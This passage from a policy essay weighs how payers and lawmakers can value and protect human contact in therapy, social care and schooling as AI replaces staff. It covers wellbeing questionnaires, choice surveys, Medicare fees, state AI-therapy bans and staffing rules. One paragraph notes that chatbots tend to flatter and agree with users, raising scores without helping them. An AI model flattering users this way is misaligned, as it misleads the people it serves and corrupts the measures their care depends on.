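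A teacher with 100 pupils a year who is that good at improving behaviour therefore helps one or two more of them to graduate. If a school replaced her with software that produced the same test scores, a funder that looked only at scores would record no loss, and the fall in graduations would appear three years later in a different set of figures. This is the same effort-shifting problem as in the clinic example, except that here there is evidence about the unmeasured part of the job.

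Jackson compared teachers with one another, not with software. A program could improve attendance among pupils who dread being wrong in front of a class, while an ordinary teacher might not. The index also doesn't measure relationships directly, since a strict teacher might reduce absences without knowing any pupil well. Grades and attendance can be unreliable measures of an automated school, because the software may set the grades and an online school may count a login as attendance. High school completion is harder to inflate this way, but a funder has to wait years for it.

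## Measuring and valuing relational outcomes

Jackson used attendance, suspension and grade records to detect part of what teachers do besides raising test scores. Payers in health and social care can ask recipients more directly, using questionnaires that economists have developed to cover company, dignity and loneliness. Some of these convert the answers into a number that a payer can compare with a cost. NICE has rarely relied on them. Two reasonable ways of pricing the same relationship can also give results different enough to reverse a decision.

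### Questionnaires that cover relationships

Like the EQ-5D, most of these questionnaires have a scoring formula based on how much other people think each answer matters. Researchers usually ask members of the public, but sometimes they ask carers, as McCaffrey, Engel and colleagues (2026) explain in *A scoping review of preference-based instruments for measuring carer outcomes*.

The Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit (ASCOT) covers the parts of life that social care can improve. Its eight questions include one on social contact and one on dignity. For social contact, the best answer is having as much contact as the person wants with people they like, and the worst is feeling isolated. The dignity question is about how people feel about themselves because of the way others help them. If dementia prevents someone from answering, a relative or a trained observer can answer for them.

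ICECAP-A measures capability, meaning what an adult is able to do or have in life. It covers stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. The attachment question has four possible answers, from being able to have "a lot" of love, friendship and support to being unable to have any.

The EQ-HWB comes from the research group behind the EQ-5D and has 25 questions on health and wellbeing, including loneliness, support and stigma. Of those three topics, the nine-question version, the EQ-HWB-9, covers only loneliness, with a question about how often the person has felt lonely in the past seven days. In a British pilot valuation, loneliness carried less weight than pain, mobility, daily activities or sadness. *Are the EQ-5D-5L and EQ-HWB-9 valid instruments for measuring informal carer outcomes*, a study from October 2026, still used the pilot values.

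Other questionnaires cover family carers, such as the widower's daughter. The CarerQol includes problems in the relationship with the person cared for, and the Carer Experience Scale covers how well the two get on. Both also measure fulfilment from caring, which the EQ-5D omits. McCaffrey and colleagues found 88 studies that used the CarerQol, but about half of all the applied studies they reviewed either used no scoring formula or did not say which one they used.

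A wellbeing-adjusted life year is a one-point increase in life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. It includes no separate question about relationships. Companionship, like health and money, counts to the extent that it makes people more satisfied with their lives.

| Measure | Bottom of the scale | Top of the scale | Can a payer apply a QALY threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
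| ASCOT | 0 is as bad as being dead (scores can go lower) | 1 is ideal | Only with an exchange rate between social care and health |
| ICECAP-A | 0 is no capability | 1 is full capability | No, it needs its own price |
| EQ-HWB-9 | 0 is as bad as being dead (scores can go lower) | 1 is the best state | In principle, once it has final values |
| CarerQol and Carer Experience Scale | 0 is the worst caring situation | 100 is the best | No |
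| Life satisfaction | 0 is not at all satisfied | 10 is completely satisfied | No, it needs its own price |

Forder and Roland (2021), in *Funding and resource decision-making for adult social care*, report that early studies suggest an ASCOT point may be worth about as much as an EQ-5D point. If that holds up, a council could compare the cost of gaining a social care QALY (a year of ideal social care quality of life) with NICE's threshold.

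### How NICE has used ASCOT and ICECAP

NICE's manual has listed ASCOT and ICECAP as possible measures of benefits beyond health since 2014. Zhang, Saygın Avşar and colleagues (2026), in *Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit and ICEpop Capability Measure in Decision Making*, searched NICE's social care and public health guidelines for both measures. Committees had seen ASCOT results for 4 of 110 guidelines and ICECAP results for 1 of 96. Three of the four researchers work at NICE.

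Even in those few guidelines, the scores seldom determined the recommendation. One committee considered a human rights course for staff who care for people with dementia. The course improved staff knowledge but not residents' ASCOT scores, and the committee did not recommend it. Another committee supported giving people a personal budget for their care, although a trial had found no overall gain on ASCOT. Few people in that trial had received their budget by the end, and a later analysis found an improvement among those who had. A third committee recommended support for people bereaved by suicide, despite no change in their ICECAP scores, because other results were better.

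Zhang and colleagues interviewed five experts about why the measures appear so rarely. They cited a shortage of social care research and the lack of an accepted price for a point on either scale. Drug companies include the EQ-5D in their trials because NICE expects it, but nobody has a similar reason to include ASCOT in a study of home care. One interviewee thought the omission was right, since the NHS exists to improve health rather than happiness. That argument does not apply to councils, which have a legal duty under the Care Act 2014 to promote wellbeing, including dignity.

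Reablement, a service that helps people regain everyday skills, improved EQ-5D scores in one study without affecting ASCOT scores, so ASCOT is not simply a more sensitive version of EQ-5D.

### The cost of a social care QALY

Forder and Roland report estimates from two studies of what English councils get for extra spending. The last column shows these estimates converted into gains per £1,000.

| Use of extra money | Cost per social care QALY | Social care QALYs per £1,000 |
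|---|---|---|
| Care for people who are not yet eligible | £15,000 or more | up to 0.067 |
| More care for existing users with low needs | £45,000 | 0.022 |
| More care for existing users with high needs | £65,000 | 0.015 |
| Higher average spending on all social care | £333,333 | 0.003 |

The last figure is 22 times the first, and it comes from a separate study that used a different method. Both studies had to estimate how people would have fared with less care, which is difficult without an experiment. England has no agreed threshold for social care, and estimates this far apart would make it hard to choose one.

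The first three rows show that measuring relationships does not always protect human care. If a council moved £1,000 of care from existing users to people who had none, the existing users would lose 0.015 to 0.022 social care QALYs and the new users could gain up to 0.067. A council that used a sensor to free some of a worker's hours for people without care could therefore raise the total ASCOT score, even though ASCOT counts company and dignity. These figures are also averages, and visits differ in value. A widower's only conversation of the day is probably worth much more to him than an extra half hour is to somebody whose family lives nearby.

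### How much loneliness the EQ-5D detects

The QALY section did not establish what share of a relationship's value a health questionnaire already captures. Majmudar's *Measuring Outcomes for Loneliness Research* gives a rough figure for loneliness, based on a survey of 2,072 Australian adults who completed the EQ-5D, the EQ-HWB and a 20-question loneliness scale.

| Level of loneliness | Average EQ-5D utility | Average EQ-HWB-9 utility |
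|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Moderate | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Moderate to high | 0.72 | 0.58 |

The most lonely group's utility is 0.17 lower than the least lonely group's on the EQ-5D and 0.30 lower on the EQ-HWB-9, so the EQ-5D difference is about 57% of the difference on the broader measure. In the earlier therapy example, the payer needed an uncounted benefit of 0.005 QALYs to keep the therapist. If the EQ-5D misses 43% of the relationship's value, the whole relationship would have to be worth about 0.012 QALYs for the uncounted part to reach 0.005.

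This comparison is between groups, and lonely people also tend to be more depressed and in worse health, so some of the extra fall on the EQ-HWB-9 may come from its questions about exhaustion or control. But five of the EQ-HWB's questions overlapped statistically with the loneliness scale and none of the EQ-5D's did, which suggests that loneliness itself matters.

### What people would pay for a human

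Economists can also value human care through stated-choice surveys, which don't require a relational questionnaire. Respondents choose repeatedly between hypothetical services that differ in several features, including price. Analysts can then estimate how much more people would pay for a human from how often they accept a higher price to get one.

Jagemann, Stegemann and colleagues (2024), in *Gender differences in preferences for mental health apps in the general population*, gave 2,108 German adults 20 choices each between treatments. The treatments came from a psychotherapist or an AI, were free or cost €35 or €120 a month, and varied in content and in how quickly the patient received feedback. About 8% of participants preferred the AI.

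The analysis gives each feature a score. Among women, a psychotherapist scored 60.8 and AI –60.8, a gap of 121.6 points. Free treatment scored 99.6, a price of €35 scored 7.6, and €120 scored –107. The first €35 therefore costs a treatment 92 points of its appeal, and each further euro costs about 1.35. To cancel out the therapist's advantage over a free AI, the therapist would have to charge

€35 + (121.6 − 92.0) / 1.35 ≈ €57 a month

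The same calculation gives about €42 for men. Jagemann and colleagues do not report these prices. The calculation assumes that the appeal falls in a straight line between €35 and €120, and it uses averages, so the results are poor estimates for any one person.

Other surveys produce much smaller estimates. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, reviewed 28 choice experiments on medical AI. In one, Chinese patients with tuberculosis would pay $3.25 more for a service from AI and a physician than for one from AI alone. In another, South Koreans would pay $2.31 a month more for a mental health chatbot with facial expressions and empathetic replies than for one with no expression, so these respondents would also pay for an imitation of a relationship.

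Effectiveness was the most important feature in 17 of the 30 uses of AI the review covered. The German survey did not tell people that the therapist and the AI worked equally well. Some of the €57 may therefore be payment for treatment that people expected to work better, a benefit that a payer would already count in QALYs.

Preferences also change with experience. German adults who had used a mental health app had nearly three times the odds of preferring AI. *A brief therapeutic conversation with AI* reports two experiments with 1,175 people, in which a single conversation with an AI acting as a therapist made participants less willing to seek human therapy. The German survey dates from 2023, and a repeat today might well find that people would pay less for human care.

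Forcing people to choose between human and AI care can also exaggerate the conflict between them. In *Conversational AI or a human professional for mental health advice?*, 52% of the 82 Australians surveyed said they would ideally use both, 27% only professionals and 20% only AI. Newer surveys try to value parts of human care separately. For example, *Healthy older adults' preferences for home care services* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offered older people in Xi'an packages in which emotional care was a separate feature from health care, safety and housework.

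### Two prices for the same relationship

In the NHS example, human therapy cost £700 and automated therapy £100. Suppose both now produce the same EQ-5D gain, so the relationship alone has to be worth the extra £600. Suppose also that patients with a therapist give an answer one level higher on ICECAP's attachment question for three months, and that this adds 0.05 to their score (both figures are invented). The gain is

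0.05 × 0.25 years = 0.0125 years of capability

Zhang and colleagues' review of NICE guidelines cites two British prices for capability. A 2020 study valued a year of full capability at £66,597. In later discussions, members of the public suggested paying £33,500 for a year of sufficient capability, a lower standard that a person meets by giving the second-best answer to all five questions. Gains above that standard are given no value. The table's figures are based on the assumption that the 0.05 gain is the same size on both scales, and on an exchange rate of £0.87 per euro.

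| Method | Value of the therapist's advantage | Worth £600? |
|---|---|---|
| Full capability at £66,597 a year | £832 | Yes |
| Sufficient capability at £33,500 a year, for a patient below the standard | £419 | No |
| Sufficient capability, for a patient already above the standard | £0 | No |
| German choice survey, women, three months | €171 (about £150) | No |
| German choice survey, men, three months | €125 (about £110) | No |

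The therapist's advantage is worth more than five times as much at the full-capability price as at the value from the survey of German women, so the payer would hire the therapist using the first figure but buy the software using the second. If the relational benefit lasted six months instead of three, the £33,500 valuation would also justify hiring the therapist for patients below the standard.

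The methods give different results partly because they value different things. Survey respondents, most of whom are not in treatment, state what they would pay out of pocket, in a country where insurance normally covers therapy. Their answers also depend on income, so a payer that relied on them would give less weight to the wishes of poorer patients. The capability method avoids that problem, but it works only if therapy changes how patients answer a broad question about love, friendship and support. A patient who trusts her therapist completely might still say she has little of any of these.

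Life satisfaction provides a further check. The British Treasury has recommended valuing a wellbeing-adjusted life year at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. At £13,000, the therapist would have to raise life satisfaction by about 0.18 points more than the app for three months to be worth the extra £600. A trial would need to be large to detect a difference of that size.

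These methods are too imprecise to set a therapist's fee, but they can rule out some decisions. If human therapy cost £100 more than the app, it would be worth the extra cost under every method in the table, except for patients who already had sufficient capability, but at £1,000 more it would not be worth it under any of them.

### Double counting and adaptation

Adding the attachment gain to the QALYs was fairly safe in this example because the two treatments had equal EQ-5D scores. When those scores differ, adding the gain can count part of the benefit twice, as with the loneliness estimates. A payer could avoid this by using one broad measure, such as the EQ-HWB-9, for both treatments. Or it could report the relational score beside the cost per QALY and leave the committee to weigh them, though NICE's record suggests the score would have little influence.

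People also adapt to poor care. After a year without visitors, the widower may tell ASCOT's researchers that he has as much company as he wants, because he has stopped wanting more. ICECAP's wording helps a little, since it asks what a person can have instead of whether they are content. But somebody who has forgotten what good company is like may also misjudge how much of it they can have. Asking the widower how many people he spoke to last week would give a check that depends less on his expectations.

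The experiments with AI therapy raise a harder version of this problem. People who wanted a human less after talking to an AI may have found the software better than they expected, or they may have come to expect less from therapy. A payer can't tell which from a single survey, but it could learn more if it spent several months following people who had tried both human and AI therapy.

### Gaming and generous scores for chatbots

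Providers have a reason to influence any score that determines their payment. A home care agency could give the questionnaire to its most sociable clients, or send a favourite worker to collect the answers. A chatbot company could influence its scores more cheaply and on a larger scale by asking users about loneliness just after a warm conversation. A payer can limit such gaming by having an independent body survey a random sample, including people who have stopped using the service. The payer can also use the scores only to decide which services to cover, so that no provider earns more for each good answer.

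Honest answers can still mislead. As the chatbot trials showed, users can rate their alliance with software about as highly as patients rate theirs with therapists. Chatbots also tend to flatter and agree with users, which may raise the scores without helping the users.

How a payer should treat a sincere high score depends on why it values the relationship. If the aim is for people to feel less lonely, a chatbot that achieves this deserves the credit. If the relationship also has value in itself, the payer has to record human contact separately, for instance by asking one question about company from people and another about company from software. Otherwise a man who talks only to a chatbot could report an excellent social life, and the payer would see no reason to send anyone.

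### Relational programmes that did not work

The PALS trial, which Band, Ellis and colleagues describe in *Assessing a facilitated social network intervention on health outcomes*, recruited 469 English adults at risk of loneliness or isolation. A trained facilitator helped one group map the people and places that mattered to them, then suggested local activities to match their interests. The other group received usual support from the community organisations that had referred them.

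After six months, the groups' mental health scores differed by 0.21 points (95% confidence interval –1.74 to 2.16), well below the 4 points that would have been a meaningful change. The trial also found no meaningful effect on loneliness, isolation or QALYs. On ICECAP, the programme's group gained no years of sufficient capability and 0.002 years of full capability, which would be worth £133 at £66,597 a year. Neither result was distinguishable from zero.

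The programme cost £52.65 per person, so at £30,000 per QALY it needed to provide only 0.0018 QALYs per person, or about 15 hours of full health, to be cost-effective. The trial was too small to rule out a benefit of that size. The pandemic also interrupted it, and fewer than half of the participants supplied both the cost and the QALY data for the main economic analysis.

PALS introduced participants to activities but did not provide a continuing relationship. Many areas had few activities to join, and transport and cost were also obstacles. Some people asked for someone to go with them the first few times. The result is therefore weak evidence about a care worker who visits every morning, but a good reason not to pay for a programme just because its aim is social.

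*The impact of loneliness on healthcare costs and service utilisation* (Eager, Baldwin and colleagues, 2025) found 19 economic evaluations of loneliness programmes, with mixed results. Only four were randomised trials, including PALS, and their results were mostly discouraging. In one trial, older people who took part in a programme of everyday activities were less lonely after two years, but the programme had only a 30% chance of being cost-effective.

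Studies with weaker designs tended to report better value. Three peer support groups for people with dementia and their carers produced an estimated £1.17 to £5.18 of social value for every £1 spent. Researchers estimated this value by pricing the benefits that participants described, without a control group to show what would have happened anyway. The group with the highest return met weekly and had ten volunteers, so unpaid work may explain part of its result.

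Payers cannot assume that reducing loneliness will cut medical bills. In one American study of 5,270 older people, Medicare spent $64 less a month on lonely people than on the others. Lonely people may have nobody to urge them to see a doctor or take them there.

A payer's goal can determine whether it funds befriending. A model of one-to-one befriending for people over 50 in Britain estimated that the NHS would recover only 44p of every £1 it spent, so an insurer looking for savings would refuse to fund it. When the model included quality of life, befriending cost about £2,900 per QALY, far below NICE's threshold.

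## Payment and legal rules that protect human contact

A payer that values human contact can pay more for care that includes a person, as Medicare already does to a small extent. Lawmakers can instead require a person whatever the price, as several American states have tried to do. Payments are more flexible than the state laws, but the existing ones are small, and providers can earn some of them with very little contact. Only one of the state laws stops insurers from paying for AI therapy, and none ensures that patients can get a human therapist.

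### What Medicare pays for trust and time

Since 2024, Medicare has paid doctors an add-on fee (billing code G2211) for visits that are part of a continuing relationship with a patient. CMS justifies the fee by "the inherent costs of building trust". Doctors could at first bill it only with office visits, but in 2026 CMS extended it to home visits, where it believes trust may matter even more.

The add-on is worth roughly $16 a visit. A doctor who visited the widower every month would earn about $190 a year from it, slightly more than the ACCESS price for a year of treatment for depression. But the payment depends on the type of visit, and Medicare doesn't check whether the patient trusts the doctor. A practice can bill it for a new patient's first appointment, and could bill it for years of hurried ones. It also applies only to medical visits, so a psychologist who has seen the same patient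 every week for two years cannot claim it.

Medicare protects therapists mainly through the value it places on their time. In 2026, CMS cut work values by 2.5%, based on five years of estimated productivity growth, but exempted timed services such as psychotherapy. In its notice *CMS releases CY 2026 PFS and QPP final rule*, the Association of American Medical Colleges expects psychologists, clinical social workers, psychiatrists and family doctors to gain, and specialties that mostly bill for procedures and imaging to lose. CMS plans to repeat the adjustment periodically. Five cuts of the same size would lower the work value of a procedure by about 12% relative to a therapy session.

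Other doctors bear much of the cost because the fee schedule has to be budget neutral, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS finalizes increased pay rates for physicians in 2026*. CMS regards this as a correction, citing long-standing criticism that Medicare overvalues certain procedures and undervalues services that take time, in a statement quoted in Open Minds' *Final Medicare Physician Fee Schedule For 2026 Includes Policies To Address Undervaluation*. From January 2027, CMS's final rule will also raise payment for collaborative care and some timed behavioural health services, as Ruder reported.

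Timed fees are fairly hard to game, since a therapist who shortens a session must bill for a shorter one. AI could still lower these fees indirectly. In future, CMS may prefer measured times to survey answers when it values services. If note-writing software cuts the paperwork around a session, CMS could then lower the fee even though the conversation lasts as long as before.

### Four possible payments for human contact

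The four designs below are hypothetical, and their figures are invented. Three use the capitated clinic from the earlier example, which receives $900 for each patient with depression. The clinic makes $100 if it provides ten sessions, $620 if it provides an app and three sessions, and $860 if it provides only the app.

Suppose the payer surveys patients and pays the clinic a $500 bonus for each one who agrees that somebody at the clinic knows them well. If 70% agree after the app plus three sessions and 20% after the app alone, the average margins per patient become $970 and $960, so the clinic earns slightly more by keeping the therapist. If 80% agree after ten sessions, the bonus would have to exceed $5,200 for the full course to be the most profitable option.

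The payer bears the cost, which averages $350 for each patient who has the app plus three sessions. The clinic could coach patients on how to answer the survey, and a software company could design its app to seem attentive. If 70% of people using only the app agreed with the statement, the bonus would no longer protect the therapist unless the statement referred specifically to a person.

**A payment for continuity.** Visit records can show who provided each visit, so continuity is harder to fake than a survey answer. A common measure is the share of visits made by the person the recipient sees most often:

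*n*ₘₐₓ / *N*

If one care worker makes 40 of the widower's 60 visits in a month, his score is 67%. A council could pay the home care agency more for clients with high scores, and the agency could use the money to persuade workers to stay. But the agency could also raise the score to 100% by cancelling the other 20 visits. The council could avoid this by paying £1 for each visit by the main worker, which would cost it £40 a month.

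The contract would also have to require a named human worker, because software has no staff turnover and would score perfectly. The agency should not lose money when the widower asks for a different worker, or it might pressure him to keep someone he dislikes.

Suppose the payer cuts the clinic's flat payment from $900 to $600 and adds $100 for each of the first three sessions with a human therapist.

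| Payment | Ten sessions | App plus three sessions | App alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat $900 | $100 | $620 | $860 |
| $600 plus $100 for each of the first three sessions | $100 | $620 | $560 |

This bonus reverses the clinic's choice, because dropping the therapist now earns it $60 less than keeping three sessions, instead of $240 more. The payer spends no more than before, so the clinic bears the cost by losing the extra profit it could make by offering only the app.

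The reversal happens because the $100 bonus exceeds the $80 cost of a session. If the payer offered $75 a session and a flat $675, the app alone would still earn $15 more. The bonus also does not restore the full course of therapy. To do that, the payer would have to add about $75 for each of the other seven sessions, which would bring the contract close to fee-for-service.

A clinic could game the payment with three ten-minute calls from three different therapists. The payer can prevent that by setting a minimum length and requiring the same therapist each time. Stopping a therapist from reading out replies written by AI would be much harder. Richard Frank's proposal to pay for automated sessions only after contact with a clinician has a similar aim, but a clinic might meet that condition with a single appointment.

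The payer could require the clinic to offer the patient half of what it saves by replacing her therapist with the app, and let her refuse. Replacing ten sessions saves $760, so she would be offered $380. Assume the app relieves depression equally well. If she values her relationship with her therapist at $200, she accepts, and both she and the clinic gain. If she values it at $1,000, she keeps her therapist. If she values it at $500, she also refuses, although the switch would save more than she loses, so a larger share would lead to better decisions.

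The clinic bears the cost, so it has a reason to claim it never planned to provide ten sessions. Some people who don't want therapy might ask for it to collect the money. A more serious problem is that $380 tempts a woman who is behind on her rent far more than a wealthy one, even if she needs the therapist more. American law also restricts gifts that could influence a Medicare patient's choice of provider. Paying the share in care, for example by spending the savings from overnight sensors on daytime company, would reduce the first problem.

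### What the seven state laws forbid

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. The laws differ in how much they ban.

| State | Main prohibition | May AI hold a therapy conversation under a professional? | Limits what insurers cover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Therapists using AI for therapy without taking part live; presenting AI as psychotherapy | Only if the therapist takes part live | Yes, from January 2027 |
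| Illinois | Offering therapy that a licensed professional does not conduct | No | No |
| Maine | Offering therapy that a licensed professional does not provide | No | No |
| Nevada | Offering AI programmed to provide mental health care | No | No |
| Rhode Island | Offering therapy that a licensed professional does not conduct | Yes, with consent and an established relationship | No |
| Tennessee | Advertising AI as a qualified mental health professional | Not covered | No |
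| Vermont | Offering mental health services that a professional does not provide | Yes, if the professional reviews and approves the service | No |

Illinois and Nevada have some of the strictest bans on AI therapy. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* sets fines of up to $10,000 per violation, and the Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) sets fines of up to $15,000. In both states, even a licensed therapist may not use AI to conduct therapy with a patient. This can rule out uses that add to human care, such as a chatbot that leads a patient through an exercise between sessions.

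Vermont and Rhode Island allow more such uses. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) lets professionals prescribe or recommend software that the FDA has authorised. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) exempts AI tools that the FDA has cleared. It took effect on 22 June, according to Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026). The act makes therapists responsible for overseeing a patient's use of AI but not for the software's outputs, so it may be unclear who is responsible for a harmful reply.

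Tennessee's law bars developers and companies from advertising AI as a qualified mental health professional and lets people sue over violations (LexBlog, 2026), but it does not ban AI therapy.

Colorado passed two laws. The first, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026), limits what therapists may do with AI, but mostly limits what companies may claim about it. It exempts wellness tools that don't treat mental disorders and that tell users they are no substitute for clinical care. The final text is narrower than one sponsor's description of the law. KUNC's *As artificial intelligence enters Colorado's medical system, state lawmakers propose some guardrails* (2026) quotes Gretchen Rydin, a sponsor who is also a therapist, as saying it makes sure that therapy "stays between humans".

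The second law is the coverage ban in Colorado's House Bill 26-1139. It applies to any service that counts as psychotherapy, so an insurer cannot avoid it by calling a chatbot something else. The law also requires a qualified human to approve any denial of coverage based on medical necessity, while AI may speed up approvals. But it does not require insurers to pay for more human therapy. State insurance law also cannot bind Medicare or employers that pay their workers' medical bills directly, and those employers cover most Americans who get insurance through a job.

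The other states' laws mostly regulate therapy providers, not payers. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026), the bans largely rely on states' power to license mental health professionals. That power may still affect payers. For example, Medicare could pay an ACCESS organisation for AI therapy in Illinois, but the state might fine the organisation for providing it. Maine may treat ACCESS differently. The law firm Orrick lists an exemption in Maine's law for AI authorised by the federal health department or CMS, but the summary in the Maine Legislature's *Disposition of bills and summaries of all laws enacted or finally passed* (2026) mentions only an exemption for research.

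Companies can avoid some of these bans by changing how they describe a product. Illinois, Nevada and Rhode Island exempt self-help products that do not claim to provide therapy, so a chatbot sold for "wellness" might hold much the same conversations as a banned therapy chatbot. Fortune (2025) reported that some apps did not block access after the first bans. An insurer could give its members a wellness app and let its network of therapists shrink without breaking the licensing laws.

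Even so, the restrictions on marketing may be worth having. Jared Moore, a Stanford researcher who has studied AI therapy, told the Daily Herald that people should not be able to find a supposedly "licensed" therapy bot in an app store. Utah addresses deception without a ban by requiring mental health chatbots to identify themselves as AI, and it also requires them to protect users' data (Lopopolo, 2026, *U.S. states are all over the map*). New York requires AI companions to detect signs of self-harm and direct users to crisis services. These rules make the software safer, but they do not stop a payer from replacing a therapist with it.

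### Staffing minimums and human teachers

Unlike a ban on software, a staffing minimum requires a provider to supply people. In May 2024 CMS set a national minimum for nursing homes of 3.48 hours of nursing care per resident per day. At least 0.55 of those hours had to come from registered nurses and 2.45 from nurse aides. A home with 100 residents would have needed about 245 hours of aides' work a day, or roughly 31 eight-hour shifts. The rule also required a registered nurse on site at all times.

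The main requirements of the federal nursing home staffing rule never took effect. A federal court in Texas struck down central parts of the rule in April 2025, Congress then delayed enforcement until 2034, and CMS repealed the staffing minimum in December 2025. Nursing homes had objected that they could not find or afford the staff, especially in rural areas. Older federal rules still require "sufficient" staff and a registered nurse for at least eight hours a day.

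The minimum would have stopped a home with a fixed daily payment from saving money by cutting aide time below 2.45 hours per resident per day. Homes would have borne the cost first, then residents and public payers if fees rose or homes closed. The rule measured only hours worked, so a home could have complied even if its aides rushed between rooms and were replaced every month. Still, a minimum can influence how a home uses technology. In Japan, homes subject to such minimums used robots mostly to help their workers.

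California has a simpler requirement for community colleges. Assembly Bill 2370, passed in 2024, requires the instructor of record for a course to be a person who meets the state's minimum qualifications for faculty. This costs colleges little, because they already employed such people. But the law does not limit how many students each instructor has, so a college could put one qualified teacher in charge of 400 students and leave most of the teaching to software.

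Nevada's law has a similar gap in schools. It bars public schools from using AI to do a counsellor's mental health work, but the ban does not require them to hire a counsellor, so a school without one can still comply.

### When a requirement works better than a price

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 1974 that requiring a fixed quantity is safer than setting a price when a small shortfall would do great harm, and that a price is better when harm grows slowly but the cost of supplying more rises steeply. A human assessment for a suicidal patient is a good case for a requirement, because missing one could be fatal. Extra sessions for a mild fear of flying are a better case for a price.

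A requirement also works when the payer doesn't know what human care costs. In the clinic example, a $100 bonus keeps the therapist only if a session costs less than $100, so it fails at a rural clinic where a session costs $110. A rule requiring three sessions would still work there, and the clinic would keep $530 of a flat $900 payment.

If the clinic can't find a therapist at any price, however, the same rule leaves its patients without therapy. The NHS example gives a rough idea of that loss. Compared with no treatment, automated therapy yielded 0.045 QALYs and human therapy 0.060. If the therapist's uncounted relational benefit is 0.005 QALYs, a patient moved from a therapist to software loses 0.020 QALYs, while a patient who gets no therapy because software is banned loses 0.045.

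On those figures, the ban does more good than harm only if it prevents at least 2.25 replacements for every person it leaves without care. If the relational benefit were 0.030 QALYs, one prevented replacement per person would be enough. These ratios leave out the money that software saves, which would weaken the case for a ban, and the risk of serious harm from a bad chatbot, which would strengthen it.

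Lawmakers could limit this problem by allowing AI therapy wherever the wait for a human therapist exceeds, say, six weeks. But an insurer could qualify for this exemption by cutting therapists' fees, which can lengthen waits. The exemption would be safer if insurers that used it had to raise those fees until the wait fell.

### Machines for the poor, or no care for the poor

Pugh fears that automated care will leave only the wealthy with access to human professionals. Payment rules could easily have this effect, because a public payer decides what care is available to people who cannot spare $150 for a private session. If better-off people leave the public service, fewer people with political influence will defend the therapists who remain in it. Colorado's legislature has declared that every resident deserves "human-centered" health care regardless of income.

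But many poor people don't have a therapist in the first place. *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear*, from the free-market think tank Reason Foundation, argues that the state could deny residents a safe and effective new treatment. Calling the treatment safe and effective is too confident for people with severe illness, since most trials excluded them. The argument is stronger for people with moderate depression who would otherwise get no treatment.

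Colorado's coverage ban could make this inequality worse. A well-off resident can pay for a therapist, or buy a $20 chatbot subscription while waiting for one. A Medicaid patient on the same waiting list may be unable to afford either, and from January 2027 her plan cannot pay for AI therapy. The ban protects her only if her plan would otherwise have replaced a therapist available to her with software.

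Each argument can be right about some patients, so a payer should check which group it is affecting. It could publish the number of human sessions per patient with depression, separately for Medicaid and commercial insurance, before and after it starts to cover AI. If the Medicaid figure falls while the commercial one holds steady, a two-tier system is developing. If neither falls, the software is probably adding to human care rather than replacing it.

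The richer and poorer tiers may both use machines, with the richer tier getting more human attention alongside them. Alpha School's wealthy families bought adult attention along with the software, and poorer children could get the same software with much less adult attention.

### A right to choose a human

Lawmakers could give each patient a right to human care on the same terms as automated care, instead of banning the software. Existing rules in Colorado and Maine protect parts of this choice, but neither requires a payer to offer a human in place of a chatbot. In Colorado, a therapist cannot turn away a client for refusing to let AI record or transcribe sessions. In Maine, a noncompete agreement for health care practitioners is now enforceable only if it recognises patients' right to choose their practitioner, which should help a patient follow a therapist who changes employer.

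A full right would let people who prefer software use it, and would protect those who value a relationship without anyone having to put a price on that relationship. It could also be expensive. In the NHS example, human therapy cost £600 more per patient than automated therapy, so if 90% of patients chose the therapist, the average saving per patient would fall from £600 to £60. Demand could be that high at first, since few participants in the German survey preferred AI.

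Because the patient would pay nothing extra, she might choose the therapist even if the relationship were worth only £50 to her. The other £550 could not be spent on somebody else's care. Charging her part of the difference would discourage that, but it would also make the right worth less to people with less money. A payer could instead give the strongest right to patients who already have a therapist, and let new patients with mild symptoms try software first, with a right to switch after a few weeks.

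Payers could undermine the right without formally refusing anyone. If a chatbot is available today but a therapist only in nine months, most people will take the chatbot. The right therefore needs a maximum wait, and therapist fees high enough to keep them in the network. The right also depends on the recipient being able to ask for human care. For a person with advanced dementia, the safer default is to keep the human visits unless someone who knows the person well, and does not benefit from the savings, agrees to replace them.
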